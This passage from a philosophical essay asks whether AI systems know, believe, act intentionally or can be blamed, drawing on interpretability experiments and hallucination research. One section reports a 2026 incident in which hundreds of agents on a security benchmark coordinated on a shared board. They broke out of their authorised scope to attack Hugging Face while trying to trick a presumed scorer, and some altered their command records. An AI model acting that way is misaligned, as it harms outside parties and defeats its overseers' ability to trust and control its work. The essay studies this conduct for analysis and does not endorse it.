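The evidence that the Othello model uses its representation of the board comes from edits that changed one square of that representation. Li and colleagues made these edits in 2,000 positions and compared the model's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. For 1,000 positions that could arise in a real game, the predictions contained an average of 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 if the model had ignored the change. For the other 1,000, which could never arise in legal play, the figures were 0.06 and 2.59, so the model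 can't have been relying on a memory of similar positions.

Probes can also miss information because researchers look for it in the wrong terms. Li and colleagues found that a simpler kind of probe, which only takes a weighted sum of activations, was wrong about at least 20 per cent of squares. They concluded that the model represented the board in a complicated way. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found that the model records whether a disc is "mine" or "yours" from the point of view of the player at that turn, rather than whether it is black or white. The simpler probe works when researchers use it to look for this.

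### Predicting well with the wrong model

A system may predict something very accurately without having worked out what lies behind it. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa and colleagues (2025) trained a network of the same general kind as a language model to predict the future positions of planets, which it did very well. They then gave it some further training to predict the force on a planet. By Newton's law, the gravitational force between two bodies is proportional to the product of their masses and falls with the square of the distance between them. The forces that the network predicted instead implied a law of gravitation that made no sense.

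Vafa and colleagues also examined the network's inductive bias, meaning how it tends to extrapolate from limited data. It did not extrapolate as a network relying on the quantities in Newton's theory would. According to *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), the failure occurred even in a network the size of GPT-2 trained on 20 billion tokens, and its cause was still unclear.

A difference between the tasks can explain the apparent conflict between this result and the Othello experiment. A system probably can't tell which Othello moves are legal without keeping track of the board, but it can predict an orbit by fitting a curve to the planet's past positions. Accurate prediction is good evidence that a system represents the underlying causes only if there is no easier way to predict accurately.

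A system can know some things even if its theory is wrong or missing. Kepler described the orbits of the planets correctly before Newton's theory of gravity, and he knew a great deal about where Mars would be, but not why it would be there. If the network can know things, it might also know where a planet is going without knowing anything about gravity. The difference matters in practice when circumstances change. Newton's law can also be used to predict what will happen if a comet passes close to Jupiter, whereas a curve fitted to old orbits may not predict this correctly.

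### Telling the familiar from the unfamiliar

People usually have some idea whether they know an answer before they give it. Lindsey and colleagues looked for something similar in Claude 3.5 Haiku by asking it which sport various people play. For Michael Jordan it answered "Basketball", but for Michael Batkin, a name it had no information about, it apologised and said it could find no record of him.

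Lindsey and colleagues traced this to groups of features, which are patterns of activity that tend to go with a recognisable topic or situation. One group, labelled "can't answer", is active by default whenever a user asks the Assistant something. A familiar name activates other features, labelled "known entity" and "known answer", which suppress the first group so that the model answers. When the researchers turned up the "known answer" features for Michael Batkin, the model named a sport for him, often chess. When they turned the same features down for Michael Jordan, it sometimes gave an uncertain reply instead of "Basketball".

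The mechanism responds to the name more than to whether the model has the answer. The model declined to name a paper by Josh Batson, one of the researchers, but for the better-known Andrej Karpathy it named a famous paper that he didn't write. Some of the "known answer" features were weakly active for Karpathy, apparently because his name was familiar, and turning them down far enough made the model decline.

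This is only part of the explanation. Turning up the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model decline to answer about Michael Jordan, and the other interventions had to be much stronger than the model's normal activity. The method also traces a simplified copy of the model, and Lindsey and colleagues say it gives them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they try. Still, the experiment shows that whether the model answers can depend on an internal signal related to what it knows. That counts against the idea that a chatbot produces an answer in the same way whether or not it has any information.

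### Why models guess

Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts. The researchers trace such invented answers, usually called hallucinations, to both stages of training.

The first stage of training teaches a model to match the text it learns from, but some facts follow no pattern. A person's birthday can't be worked out from other facts about them, so a model can learn it only from text that states it. A method due to Alan Turing uses the share of observations that occur only once to estimate how often the next observation will be new. If 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, about 20 per cent of the birthdays that come up next will be missing from that text. Kalai and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, a model with only this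 first stage of training should get at least about that proportion wrong.

Later training could teach the model to admit when it doesn't know, but the usual tests discourage this. Most give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know", so even guessing a birthday at random, which earns 1/365 of a point on average, scores better than admitting ignorance. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty and the tenth gave only partial credit. They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each mistake. If t is 0.9, a mistake loses 9 points. An answer with probability p of being correct then earns p − 9(1 − p) = 10p − 9 points on average, so answering beats "I don't know" only if p is above 0.9. *Evaluating large language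 models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), their later article in *Nature*, makes the same general case against grading on accuracy alone. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* adds that hallucinations are not inevitable, since a model can decline to answer.

Hallucinations don't prove that chatbots know nothing, though people often cite them as proof. A student who bluffs in an exam because blanks earn no marks can still know the answers to other questions. But if a chatbot bluffs, its confident answers are poor evidence of belief, and its correct answers may be lucky guesses. One can test for guessing by asking the same question repeatedly and in different words. A model that gives Einstein's birthday correctly every time is less likely to be guessing than one that gives three different dates for Kalai's. Researchers already use inconsistency between answers to detect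 hallucinations. Consistency isn't enough for knowledge, though, because a model can consistently repeat a common misconception from its training text.

Another test is calibration. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70 per cent of the days for which she gives a 70 per cent chance of rain. Kalai and colleagues argue that the first stage of training pushes models towards calibration, because correcting probabilities that are systematically too high or too low would improve a model's score. They reproduce results consistent with this, in which GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions were well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards.

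Good calibration suggests that a model's probabilities reflect how much information it has, which helps people decide whether to rely on it. But calibration doesn't require knowledge. Someone who assigns every date a 1/365 chance of being your birthday is perfectly calibrated but has no idea when it is.

### Whether information in use is belief

The experiments show that models contain information about boards, states and names, and that this information affects their output. A thermostat also contains information that affects its output. Many older ones have a strip of two metals that bends and closes a circuit as the room cools. An engineer could read the temperature from the bend, and could turn on the heating by bending the strip herself. If containing such information were enough for belief, the thermostat would believe that the room was cold.

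The most obvious difference is that the strip does only one thing. In the Dallas example, the model can combine the information about Texas with a request for a capital, and it could presumably also use it to answer a question about the state's largest city or its neighbours. We can normally use a belief for many purposes. If you believe that a bridge is closed, you will take another route, warn your friends and wonder when it will reopen. The more ways a model can use a piece of information, the more that information resembles a belief rather than a bent strip.

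For someone who takes Dennett's view, this may be all there is to believing something. If we can predict what a chatbot will do across many tasks by supposing that it believes Lima is the capital of Peru, then it believes it. List requires more, since he treats successful explanation only as evidence of a real state, but the interventions provide some of the further evidence he needs. Cappelen and Dever's rule that anything which reliably gives correct answers on a topic knows things about it would credit a chatbot with knowing Einstein's birthday but not Kalai's. (Whether the believer would be the network, the conversation or the character is a separate problem.)

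Searle would accept the measurements but deny that they reveal any belief. The Othello model seems to fit his argument well. It has only ever received sequences made from 60 meaningless tokens. If some other process had the same structure, say a rule for which seats in a theatre change hands, the same activations would fit that too. Nothing inside the model makes them about discs rather than seats. The researchers supplied that interpretation when they labelled the squares for the probe. This argument is less convincing for a chatbot that can look at a photograph of Lima or search for the city's weather, because far fewer interpretations would fit everything it does. Searle, however, meant his answer about the robot with a camera to cover that case too.

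Freire and colleagues describe an intermediate position, proposed by Yildirim and Paul, that language models have "instrumental knowledge", which consists of statistical connections that support useful predictions but falls short of a grounded understanding of concepts. Goddu and colleagues reply that the models don't know anything, and that attributing even part of human knowledge to them is "misguided and downright dangerous" because it leads people to underestimate the models' limitations. This risk is a good reason to be careful about saying "it knows" to someone who will rely on the answer, but not a reason to think the statement is false, since true statements can also mislead people.

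Some of this disagreement disappears if one specifies the sense of "know." Few people would deny that a chatbot stores the capital of Peru, or that it can find the capital of the state containing Dallas. They disagree about whether it believes either answer. A functionalist has a strong case that a model believes facts that it states consistently and can combine with others, but even a functionalist should say that it has no belief about an obscure person's birthday.

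### What an image model knows

An image model can seem to know a lot about how things look. If you ask Stable Diffusion for a car in a street, the car usually stands on the road and hides part of what is behind it. The developers trained the first version of this model on flat pictures without any information about distance. Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg (2023) investigated whether it represents depth anyway in *Beyond Surface Statistics*.

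The researchers used the image model to generate 1,000 pictures in 15 steps each, and kept 617 after removing corrupted, offensive and unsuitable ones. Because there was no real scene to measure, they used other programs to estimate the main object's outline and the distance to everything in each finished picture. They then trained simple probes on 246 of the pictures and tested them on the other 371. The score for locating the main object was twice the area shared by the probe's outline and the program's outline, divided by the sum of the two outlines' areas, so 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no overlap. The average score at the last step was 0.85, while the best score for a model with random weights was 0.30. The probes' typical error in estimating depth was 0.47, compared with 0.95 with random weights.

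The information appeared surprisingly early. A probe could outline the main object at the second step, when a person would see little but noise. In one example, a probe recovered the layout of a hotel room by step 5, while the program that estimates depth from pictures could not do so until step 11.

Chen and colleagues also tested whether the model used this information. Keeping the prompt and starting noise the same, they altered the activations in the first five steps so that the probe placed the main object somewhere else. They did this five times for each of the 371 pictures. The median overlap with the intended position was 0.69 for the object in the new picture, compared with 0.46 for the object in the original. In one series, they moved a motorbike across a scene. Altering the representation of depth also changed the depth of the finished picture, reducing the median error from 1.02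 to 0.63. The control was far from perfect, but the model was clearly using information about both position and depth.

This resembles the Othello result, except that the Othello model's representation can be wrong, because there is a fact about which discs are on the board after a given list of moves. When an image model represents a motorbike as three metres in front of a wall, there is no motorbike or wall for it to be wrong about. The representation helps determine what the picture will show, as a painter's rough sketch does. It doesn't record how anything is, so it can't be a true belief about the scene or amount to knowing that the motorbike is there.

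The finished picture does not assert anything either. If a chatbot outputs that horses have five legs, the sentence is false, but a picture of a five-legged horse is neither true nor false until someone uses it to make a claim, for instance by printing it in a zoology textbook. The model could be said to believe general truths, such as that near objects hide far ones, but these might be present only in how it draws, just as a child can follow the rules of grammar without ever having heard of a verb.

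It is more natural to credit the model with a skill. In some further examples, Chen and colleagues added a second object to the model's representation of depth and moved it further back. The model sometimes drew that object out of focus, as it might look in a photograph, without being told to. If a skill is a flexible ability to get a certain kind of result, the model knows how to draw a scene in depth without believing anything about the scene. But if a skill must be exercised on purpose, as when a painter blurs the hills behind a portrait, whether the model has one depends on whether it does anything on purpose.

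## Whether an AI system acts intentionally

An image model that blurs a distant object produces its picture and stops, which leaves little to go on in deciding whether it did so on purpose. Language models and tool-using systems give researchers more to examine. The standard theory of action and Anscombe's question "Why?" together suggest three demands that researchers can test:

1. A goal that the system represents guides its behaviour.
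2. The behaviour changes suitably when circumstances change.
3. The reasons the system gives are the ones that moved it.

A knee that jerks when a doctor taps it fails the first demand, since no goal guides it. A clockwork toy that keeps walking after it has hit the wall fails the second. The third comes from Anscombe, who held, as Wong explains in *Interrogating artificial agency*, that an action is intentional only if the person is in a position to answer "Why?" from her own point of view. This demand is strict, since many philosophers would say that a dog digging for a bone it buried acts intentionally, although it can't tell anyone its reason. A system that met only the first two demands might act as a dog does.

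Wong argues that researchers have to examine both a system's behaviour and its internal organisation. People are too quick to see agency in behaviour, as they do with Heider and Simmel's moving triangles. If researchers found nothing inside a system that could support agency, they would surely stop calling it an agent, whatever its behaviour. But if they insisted on the internal organisation that humans have, they might exclude agents that work differently.

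### A rhyme chosen in advance

Lindsey and colleagues found evidence that when Claude 3.5 Haiku writes a rhyming couplet, it selects the rhyme before it starts the second line and builds the line towards it, even though it produces one token at a time. They had expected it to write the line word by word and look for a rhyme only at the end.

Researchers gave a language model the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it added "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit", which both rhyme with "grab it", were active at the line break, before the model had produced any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the wording in the middle of the line changed to suit "habit" instead. The planned word therefore affected the words leading up to it as well as the ending.

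The researchers also injected features for "rabbit" and "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended the line with the injected word in 70 per cent of cases. In one poem, which began with a silver moon, the model's second line originally ended in "peaceful night". With "green" injected, the line became "Upon the meadow's verdant green", and with "rabbit", the moon lit the path of a lone white rabbit. In the carrot poem, the researchers suppressed the planned words and injected "green" at one token after another, and this had an effect only at the line break. So they had located the plan, and the injection was not just making "green" more likely everywhere.

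This is the same kind of evidence that the Othello experiment gave for a representation of the board, except that the state here represents something that doesn't exist yet. The state also shapes the steps towards that thing, much as an intention to catch the nine o'clock train shapes when someone leaves the house. This meets a good part of the first demand.

Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because their method missed some or because Claude doesn't always plan. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui looked for the same thing in three other families of models, Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3, at more than ten sizes. In all three families, a probe could read information about the coming rhyme at the end of the first line, and the signal was stronger in larger models. But when Ma and Rui intervened on the activations, they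 found that only Gemma-3-27B relied on that information. One therefore can't infer from Claude that language models in general plan their rhymes.

Someone who holds the instrument view can accept the experiment and reply that it shows a mechanism rather than a motive. A satellite navigation device stores a destination and works out the turns that lead to it. If you change the stored destination from Leeds to York, the turns change too, but nobody thinks the device wants to go to York. Similarly, the state at the line break explains why the line ends in "rabbit", but the model rhymes in the first place because somebody asked for a couplet.

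The reply is right that the experiment identifies a plan for one line and not a lasting desire. It is less clear that a motive must be more than a state that represents an outcome and steers behaviour towards it. If the outcome must also mean something to the system, the reply depends on the argument from meaning. If the system must care about rabbits for their own sake, most human plans fail that test too, since a poet who settles on "rabbit" usually just needs a rhyme. The reply's better point is that the navigation device also represents a goal, so meeting the first demand can't be enough by itself.

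### If actions had different effects

The second demand resembles a definition that Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) propose in *Discovering Agents*. Roughly, agents are systems that would change their policy, meaning their rule for what to do in each situation, if their actions had different effects. Kenton and colleagues wanted a definition because people who analyse a system's safety often assume which parts of it are agents. From the definition, they derive a procedure for discovering agents from data.

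A thermostat shows how the definition works. Suppose it closes a circuit that turns on a heater whenever the room falls below twenty degrees. An electrician then replaces the heater with an air conditioner. At nineteen degrees the thermostat still closes the circuit, and it keeps the circuit closed as the room gets colder. Its action now has the opposite effect, but its policy is the same. A person working the switch by hand would soon stop, so by this definition the person is an agent and the thermostat on its own is not.

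The answer changes if the system includes the people who make thermostats. If the manufacturer had known that the device would control an air conditioner, its engineers would have mounted the metal strip the other way round. The policy would have been different, but only because the engineers adapted it. So one has to specify what the system includes before applying the definition.

The same is true of trained models. The kind of learning Butlin describes makes a robot more likely to open a door if a larger reward lies behind it. If there had been nothing behind the door during training, the robot would have learned to take the coin instead. So the robot and its training together adapt. But if developers fix the weights and then remove the reward, a robot that has learned only a habit will keep opening the door, just as the thermostat keeps cooling the room. Likewise, nothing that happens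 to a finished image generator's pictures changes how it makes the next one.

A tool-using system can do better even with fixed weights, because it receives the results of its actions as text. Suppose it saves its work with one command, checks the file and finds it empty. If it then switches to another command, it has adapted to a change in what its action does. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* includes this kind of adaptation in its definition of agents, which observe the effects of their actions and use the feedback to adapt. That definition concerns what a system actually does, while the one from Kenton and colleagues concerns what it would do, so a system that never encountered a surprise could still satisfy theirs.

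Whether a system has one complicated policy or switches between several simple ones is partly a matter of description. The tool-using system could be said to have changed its policy, or to have always had the policy "if one command fails, try another", in which case the thermostat just has a shorter rule. A person could be described in the same way, with a policy that might be "if the switch cools the room, leave it off". It is more useful to compare how many kinds of change a system can cope with, especially changes that nobody prepared it for.

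Failing to adapt is harder to interpret than adapting. A hiker who can't read a map may walk away from the village she badly wants to reach. To measure how strongly a system pursues a goal, researchers therefore have to measure its abilities separately. If a system keeps using the faulty command, they could show it the empty file and ask whether the work is there. If it can't tell, it lacks an ability. If it can tell but keeps using the command, that is some evidence that saving the work was not guiding what it did.

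On the instrument view, even a system that adapts is an instrument, because people gave it its task. A guided missile changes course to follow its target, but it serves the aims of whoever fired it. Chai and Railton describe a less obvious example, the game-playing program AlphaZero. It learned chess and Go by playing against itself, made entirely novel moves, and played better as its developers removed human input. Although nobody supplied those moves, people still decided that it should win at chess.

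An accountant who is assigned a tax return still prepares it intentionally, so carrying out a task that someone else set can still be intentional. Chai and Railton point out that people and other animals form and change their end goals as well as their plans, so a system that can only pursue goals it receives lacks something that natural agents have. This makes it a more limited kind of agent than a person, but it could still do some things intentionally.

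### Stated and actual reasons

Language models do worst on the third demand. Claude said it had carried the one when adding 36 and 59, but it had reached 95 another way. Lindsey and colleagues say this mismatch arises because the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, but learned to do them through whatever adjustments to its weights produced the right answers. Its explanation can therefore be fluent and plausible without describing what it did.

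But this is a failure to report a method, whereas Anscombe's question is about reasons. Most people can't say how they recognise a friend's face either, but they can say why they crossed the road to greet her. To test a system's account of its reasons, researchers need a case in which they know what led it to act.

Researchers can use a hint to test whether a model's written reasoning includes the reason that moved it. Suppose a model answers a multiple-choice question with A. The researchers ask it again, adding a note that a professor thinks the answer is C. If the model answers C much more often over many runs with the note than without it, the note must have made the difference. The researchers then check whether the reasoning the model wrote before its answer mentions the professor or leaves that reason out and argues for C entirely from the facts of the question. They don't have to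 look inside the model for this test, but they have to repeat the question because the random draw of tokens could change a single answer.

Lindsey and colleagues say that a model's written reasoning often misrepresents its internal reasoning. People also give wrong explanations of their own behavior. A man who snaps at his children may sincerely blame the noise when the cause is a missed lunch. He has still done something intentionally, and he is usually right about his reasons for ordinary actions, such as going to the kitchen. If he were wrong about why he did nearly everything, we might begin to doubt that he was acting for reasons in Anscombe's sense.

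Defenders of the instrument view can say that a model's stated reasons are just more text, produced by imitating people who had reasons. This reply is strong when the explanation comes after the act, as in the arithmetic case. It is weaker when the model writes its reasoning first, because the model then takes that reasoning as input when it produces the rest of its output. Researchers could change one sentence in the middle of the reasoning, such as "the bridge is closed", and see whether the system picks a different route. If it does, the sentence functioned partly as a reason does. But the test can't rule out influences that the written reasoning omits, such as the professor.

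### What the systems at Hugging Face were trying to find out

In July 2026, OpenAI was running tool-using systems on ExploitGym, a set of computer-security tasks, when many of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had asked them to. Investigators from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, examined the systems' messages and written reasoning. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 systems that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a shared board, and about 700 of the systems joined the attack.

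Each system had to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves a task is complete. The instructions said a system would fail if it used any method except the intended one. But METR cites an estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks can't be completed that way. The systems soon found another way to produce the flag for any task. They concluded from reading the paper about ExploitGym that an automatic scorer would read the record of their work and disqualify any system that had got the flag improperly. They began a large joint effort to discover how the scorer worked and trick it, which led to the attack.

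METR therefore explains the attack mainly as an attempt to get information. The investigators had AI systems classify the written reasoning of 100 systems that joined during the busiest hour, allowing more than one motive for each. The classifiers found an interest in the scorer in 97 cases, an interest in solutions or records of other attempts in 89, and a wish to help the other systems in 21. Understanding or getting access to the scorer appeared to be the main motive for about 60 per cent. In a short summary, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, also gives learning how to trick the scorer as the most common reason.

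The exact numbers are not very reliable. METR didn't have time to check the classifications in detail, and GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that produced them, often uncritically adopted the point of view of the system whose record it was reading. GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, though it accounted for only about 5 per cent of the systems involved.

The systems' mistaken belief that they would be checked is better evidence for explaining their behaviour in terms of beliefs and goals. OpenAI had not set up any check on how the systems obtained the flags, and METR's understanding is that they could have submitted the flags they already had and received a perfect score. A check that doesn't exist can't cause anything, so a representation of one must have kept them working. Similarly, a burglar may tiptoe past an empty kennel because he thinks there is a dog in it.

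The systems also changed their plans in ways that served the goal of passing. One had prepared an experiment on the scorer that might have spoiled its own submission. It estimated that the risk outweighed the value of what it could still learn, and removed the experiment minutes before submitting. After another system's run ended permanently during a risky test, others posted warnings not to repeat the test. Systems that had already seen an improperly obtained flag thought they had nothing left to lose, and others used that belief to persuade them to sacrifice their runs for information.

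The systems probably didn't write their reasoning for the scorer's benefit. Systems altered the record of their own commands in at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts, mostly or entirely as small tests, but METR found no interest in altering their written reasoning. METR isn't sure why, but suggests it may be because OpenAI tries to avoid training on such reasoning. This makes the reasoning better evidence than a prepared statement would be, but the investigators had no equivalent of the hint test to show that the stated reasons caused the systems' actions.

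#### An account without motives

In principle, one could explain all this from the weights and the text alone, without mentioning beliefs or goals. But as List points out, an explanation at one level doesn't make an explanation at another level false or dispensable. The more interesting rivals are explanations that people could use in practice.

One possibility is that the systems were copying one another. A language model continues a text in keeping with what is already there, and the board was full of messages about attacking Hugging Face. Of 533 systems that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 per cent quickly joined in. Many took up a job without much deliberation, often with no clear idea how the attack would help them. A researcher also told the investigators that developers had trained the systems to collaborate with others in certain cases,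 which might explain why the systems treated messages on the board as instructions. The investigators did not pursue this because it was outside the agreed scope.

This account may explain as much as METR's does about many of the systems that joined late. It explains less about the systems that began the effort, because they had nobody to copy. It also doesn't explain why so much of the work was about a scorer, unless one adds that the earliest systems were looking for a way to pass.

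The two accounts make different predictions, so an experiment could distinguish them. Researchers could give new copies of the model the same tasks and message board, and tell half of them, truthfully, that the scorer checks only the flag. If the copies join to learn about the scorer, those told about the flag should submit their flags and stop. If they join because others are joining, being told should make little difference. METR couldn't have run this test on the main model involved, because OpenAI had deactivated it and restricted access even for its own researchers.

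A reader commenting on a post by one of the investigators on the blog Planned Obsolescence offered a simpler explanation. Perhaps the system was trying very hard to complete its task, and communicating, hiding information and influencing the evaluator were useful ways to do that. This explanation replaces several motives with one, but it still attributes a motive to the system. To avoid doing so, one would have to say that training had favoured whatever outputs led to a pass. That could explain why the systems persist, but it wouldn't explain why their persistence took the form of research into a scorer. Similarly, evolution explains why people get hungry, but to explain why someone looked for the biscuits in the left-hand cupboard, one has to mention where she thought they were.

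#### Whose task it was

The instrument view's reply that the task came from people is only partly true here. People told the systems to get the flags, but the instructions ruled out other methods, and the systems often recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside the task. One wrote that the user "only authorizes target server", which excluded Hugging Face. Another considered emailing a real researcher to ask for data, asked the board for permission, and dropped the idea when a third system objected that this would be manipulating someone outside the test. Such concerns seldom limited what the systems did, but in that case the objection seems to have served as a reason for dropping the idea.

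No one had assigned the systems to help one another, either. Several risked failing their own tasks to get information that only the others could use, and one described this in its reasoning as "altruistic". If training to collaborate produced this tendency, the developers caused it, but they also caused many things they didn't want.

Bryson could call this a malfunction and hold OpenAI answerable, but "malfunction" describes only how the behaviour relates to OpenAI's purposes. A guard dog that learns to open the fridge has gone wrong as a guard dog, but it still opens the fridge to get food.

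The remaining reply is that a mechanism is not a motive, and the systems' mistake about the scorer makes this harder to maintain than the rhyme did. Unlike Keshet's thermometer, these systems could be wrong without anything in them having failed. They drew a reasonable conclusion from a published description that didn't match what OpenAI had set up, so their mistake is more like that of the woman who thinks there is a dog in the yard. Searle would answer that the investigators read the sentences about the scorer as true or false, but that to the systems those sentences were only symbols. If he is right, nothing the systems did was intentional, but the investigators would still have to mention the imagined scorer to explain why the systems acted as they did.

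## Whether holding a program responsible is a category mistake

Bryson could say that OpenAI must answer for what its systems did to Hugging Face. Some people go further and say that blaming the systems themselves would make no sense. They sometimes call this a "category mistake", a term from Gilbert Ryle's *The Concept of Mind* (1949).

Ryle imagined a foreigner visiting Oxford or Cambridge for the first time. After seeing the colleges, libraries, playing fields, museums, laboratories and offices, he asks where the university is. He thinks the university is another building he hasn't seen yet, but it is just the way everything he has seen is organised.

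By contrast, the visitor makes an ordinary false statement if he says that the main library is by the river when it is in the high street. He would have been right if the builders had chosen the riverside site, but no amount of building could put the university itself between the library and the museum. This suggests testing whether a statement could be true under any facts. If it could, it isn't a category mistake, but if it couldn't, it may be one or a mistake of some other kind. For example, "91 is a prime number" would be false whatever the world was like, but someone who says it has only got the arithmetic wrong.

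To apply the test to programs, one has to specify what "program" means. It can mean the written instructions, which are like a recipe. A burnt dinner may be the fault of the cook or the recipe's author, but no improvement to a recipe could make the recipe itself deserve blame. Blaming code, or the list of numbers that makes up a model's weights, is therefore a category mistake. But people who blame a program usually mean the running system, which reads files, sends messages and occasionally breaks into websites. The comparison with a recipe doesn't show whether blaming that system is a category mistake.

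### Five senses of "responsible"

The answer also depends on what "responsible" means. It can mean causing harm, being legally liable, deserving blame, having a task or being answerable, and the test gives different results for these five senses.

| Sense | Example | Could it be true of a running program? |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | The frost was responsible for the burst pipe. | Yes, and it often is. |
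| Assigned task | The porter is responsible for locking the gates. | Yes, if it means only that people have given the program a job. |
| Answerability | The minister is responsible to parliament for the delay. | Yes, if the program could give its real reasons and respond to criticism of them. |
| Legal liability | The owner is responsible for what her dog breaks. | Yes, if the law provided for it. |
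| Blame | The driver was responsible for the crash because she was texting. | Philosophers disagree. |

Some people object to calling programs responsible even as causes. In *Articulation of Decision Responsibility*, Hill discusses a statement that computers have been responsible for sudden stock-market crashes. She would attribute the crashes instead to people's reliance on programs that carry out predetermined trading rules. In her view, a program never decides anything, but implements decisions that people made earlier and elsewhere. This fits a rule such as "sell if the price falls by five per cent". Hill extends it to trained systems because somebody planned to look for the patterns they find. But planning to look for patterns is different from deciding what a system will do with them, and nobody at OpenAI had decided that its systems should attack Hugging Face. In any case, a program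 can be a cause even if people made all the decisions, just as a bullet can cause a death that somebody planned.

Engineers also say that a program is responsible for backing up files, which is true in the sense that people have given it that job. A person's job normally brings duties, so a porter who leaves the gates open has neglected his duty. A backup program that fails to run has only failed to work, unless it can have duties. Whether it can depends on much the same considerations as whether it can deserve blame.

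Being answerable for something means that others may demand your reasons, and that you can defend those reasons or admit they were bad. A record of a program's calculations does not meet this demand, because it lists causes rather than reasons. A chatbot can also offer a justification and revise it when the user objects. However, the reasons it gives are often not the ones that led to its answer, as with Claude's account of how it added 36 and 59. Researchers needed experiments to discover this, whereas a category mistake, such as expecting to find the university next to the library, can be recognized from the meanings of the words. If better training made a system's stated reasons match its actual ones, the case against calling it answerable would be weaker. So the claim that today's chatbots are answerable for their advice may be false, but it isn't a category mistake.

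Legislatures and courts decide what can be held legally liable. They already treat corporations as legal persons, and in maritime law a claimant can sue a ship. Bhargava and Velasquez (2019), in *Is Corporate Responsibility Relevant to Artificial Intelligence Responsibility?*, discuss a European Union proposal to give smart robots legal personhood. They think the legal treatment of corporations may be a sufficient precedent for the proposal, but that it doesn't help determine whether a robot could be morally responsible.

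### Whether a program could deserve blame

Carissa Véliz argues in *Moral Zombies* (2021) that algorithms can't be morally responsible because they aren't sentient. A zombie, in philosophy, is an imaginary being that is physically just like a person but has no experiences. Véliz thinks that such a being could not be a moral agent, and that algorithms resemble it in the relevant way. Her argument has roughly these steps:

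1. To be morally responsible, one must be able to act for moral reasons.
2. To act for moral reasons, one must value things and understand what it means to hurt someone.
3. Only something that can feel is able to value things or understand what pain is.
4. Algorithms can't feel anything.
5. So algorithms can't be morally responsible.

For an algorithm, Véliz says, a value is at most an item on a list, perhaps with a number that represents its importance.

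The third step is the most disputable. People who have never been able to feel physical pain can still understand that it is wrong to break someone's arm. Véliz can answer that they know what fear and grief are like and can work out the rest from that. Something that had never felt anything might still know what injures people, how they behave when hurt, and how much they will give up to protect their children from pain. Véliz would say that it had no idea why any of this mattered. That is plausible, but someone who thinks that understanding a reason consists in responding to it properly would disagree.

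*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a handbook chapter, gives a different argument for a similar conclusion. It argues that a responsible person is a fitting target for reactions such as anger and punishment, and that there is no point in directing these at something they can't affect. The chapter concludes that it would be "downright absurd" to hold present machines responsible. This argument can't be quite right, because people blame the dead, whom anger can't affect. Perhaps a person is responsible only if blame could have hurt her when she acted, but then the reason for this requirement can't be that blaming her now would have a point.

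The word "absurd" suggests a category mistake, but the chapter also considers whether machines might one day feel pain. It imagines a scientist who, over a month, replaces the cells of a person's body with microchips that do exactly what the cells did. The chapter doesn't predict that robots will feel pain, but it argues that one shouldn't dismiss the idea as nonsense. Feeling pain would not be enough for responsibility, since a dog can feel pain and isn't to blame for knocking over a vase with its tail. If a machine could acquire whatever is missing, the claim that today's machines are to blame is obviously false rather than confused.

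Véliz's argument leads to the same result, although she calls algorithms incoherent as moral agents. The fourth step of her argument is a claim about what algorithms are like. If algorithms are not blameworthy because they feel nothing, an artificial system that could feel might be blameworthy. Even if no machine could ever feel anything, calling one blameworthy might be necessarily false, like calling 91 a prime number, rather than a category mistake, like looking for the university among the libraries.

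Keshet's conditions for moral responsibility, that a system's states have meaning for the system itself and that it can take its actions as its own, can also be read as capacities that a machine might acquire. He allows that intrinsic intentionality may have a physical basis, and he argues from the way developers build and train language models. He also writes that there is no evidence that these models have a first-person perspective. This would be an odd thing to say if the idea of a machine having one were confused, because evidence would then be irrelevant. So if Keshet is right about today's models, the claim that they deserve blame is false, but it could be true of a different machine. He also points out that one can judge a system's output to be incorrect or inappropriate without holding the system responsible.

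Some philosophers think a machine could qualify as a moral agent without being conscious. Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, describe a standard view that a moral agent must be able to deliberate rationally and recognise moral requirements, and that both abilities depend on consciousness. On this view, a bear that steals food from campers isn't a moral agent, because although it is conscious and acts purposefully, it can't recognise that stealing is wrong. Formosa and colleagues leave open whether a future system could have a limited moral agency without consciousness. They think present systems are far from it, partly because these systems can't critically revise the values that training imposes on them. They compare such systems to people who grew up under severe oppression. The comparison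 only partly supports their case, because we don't usually think that a harsh upbringing removes all of a person's responsibility for what she does.

### Accountability without blame

Floridi and Sanders try to avoid the question of what a machine understands by separating accountability from responsibility. They count a system as accountable for a harm if it is the source of the harm and meets their test for agency, which doesn't require a mind. People can respond by modifying the system, disconnecting it from a network or deleting it. Floridi and Sanders compare such a system to a search-and-rescue dog, which can be the source of a morally good action although nobody thinks it is morally responsible.

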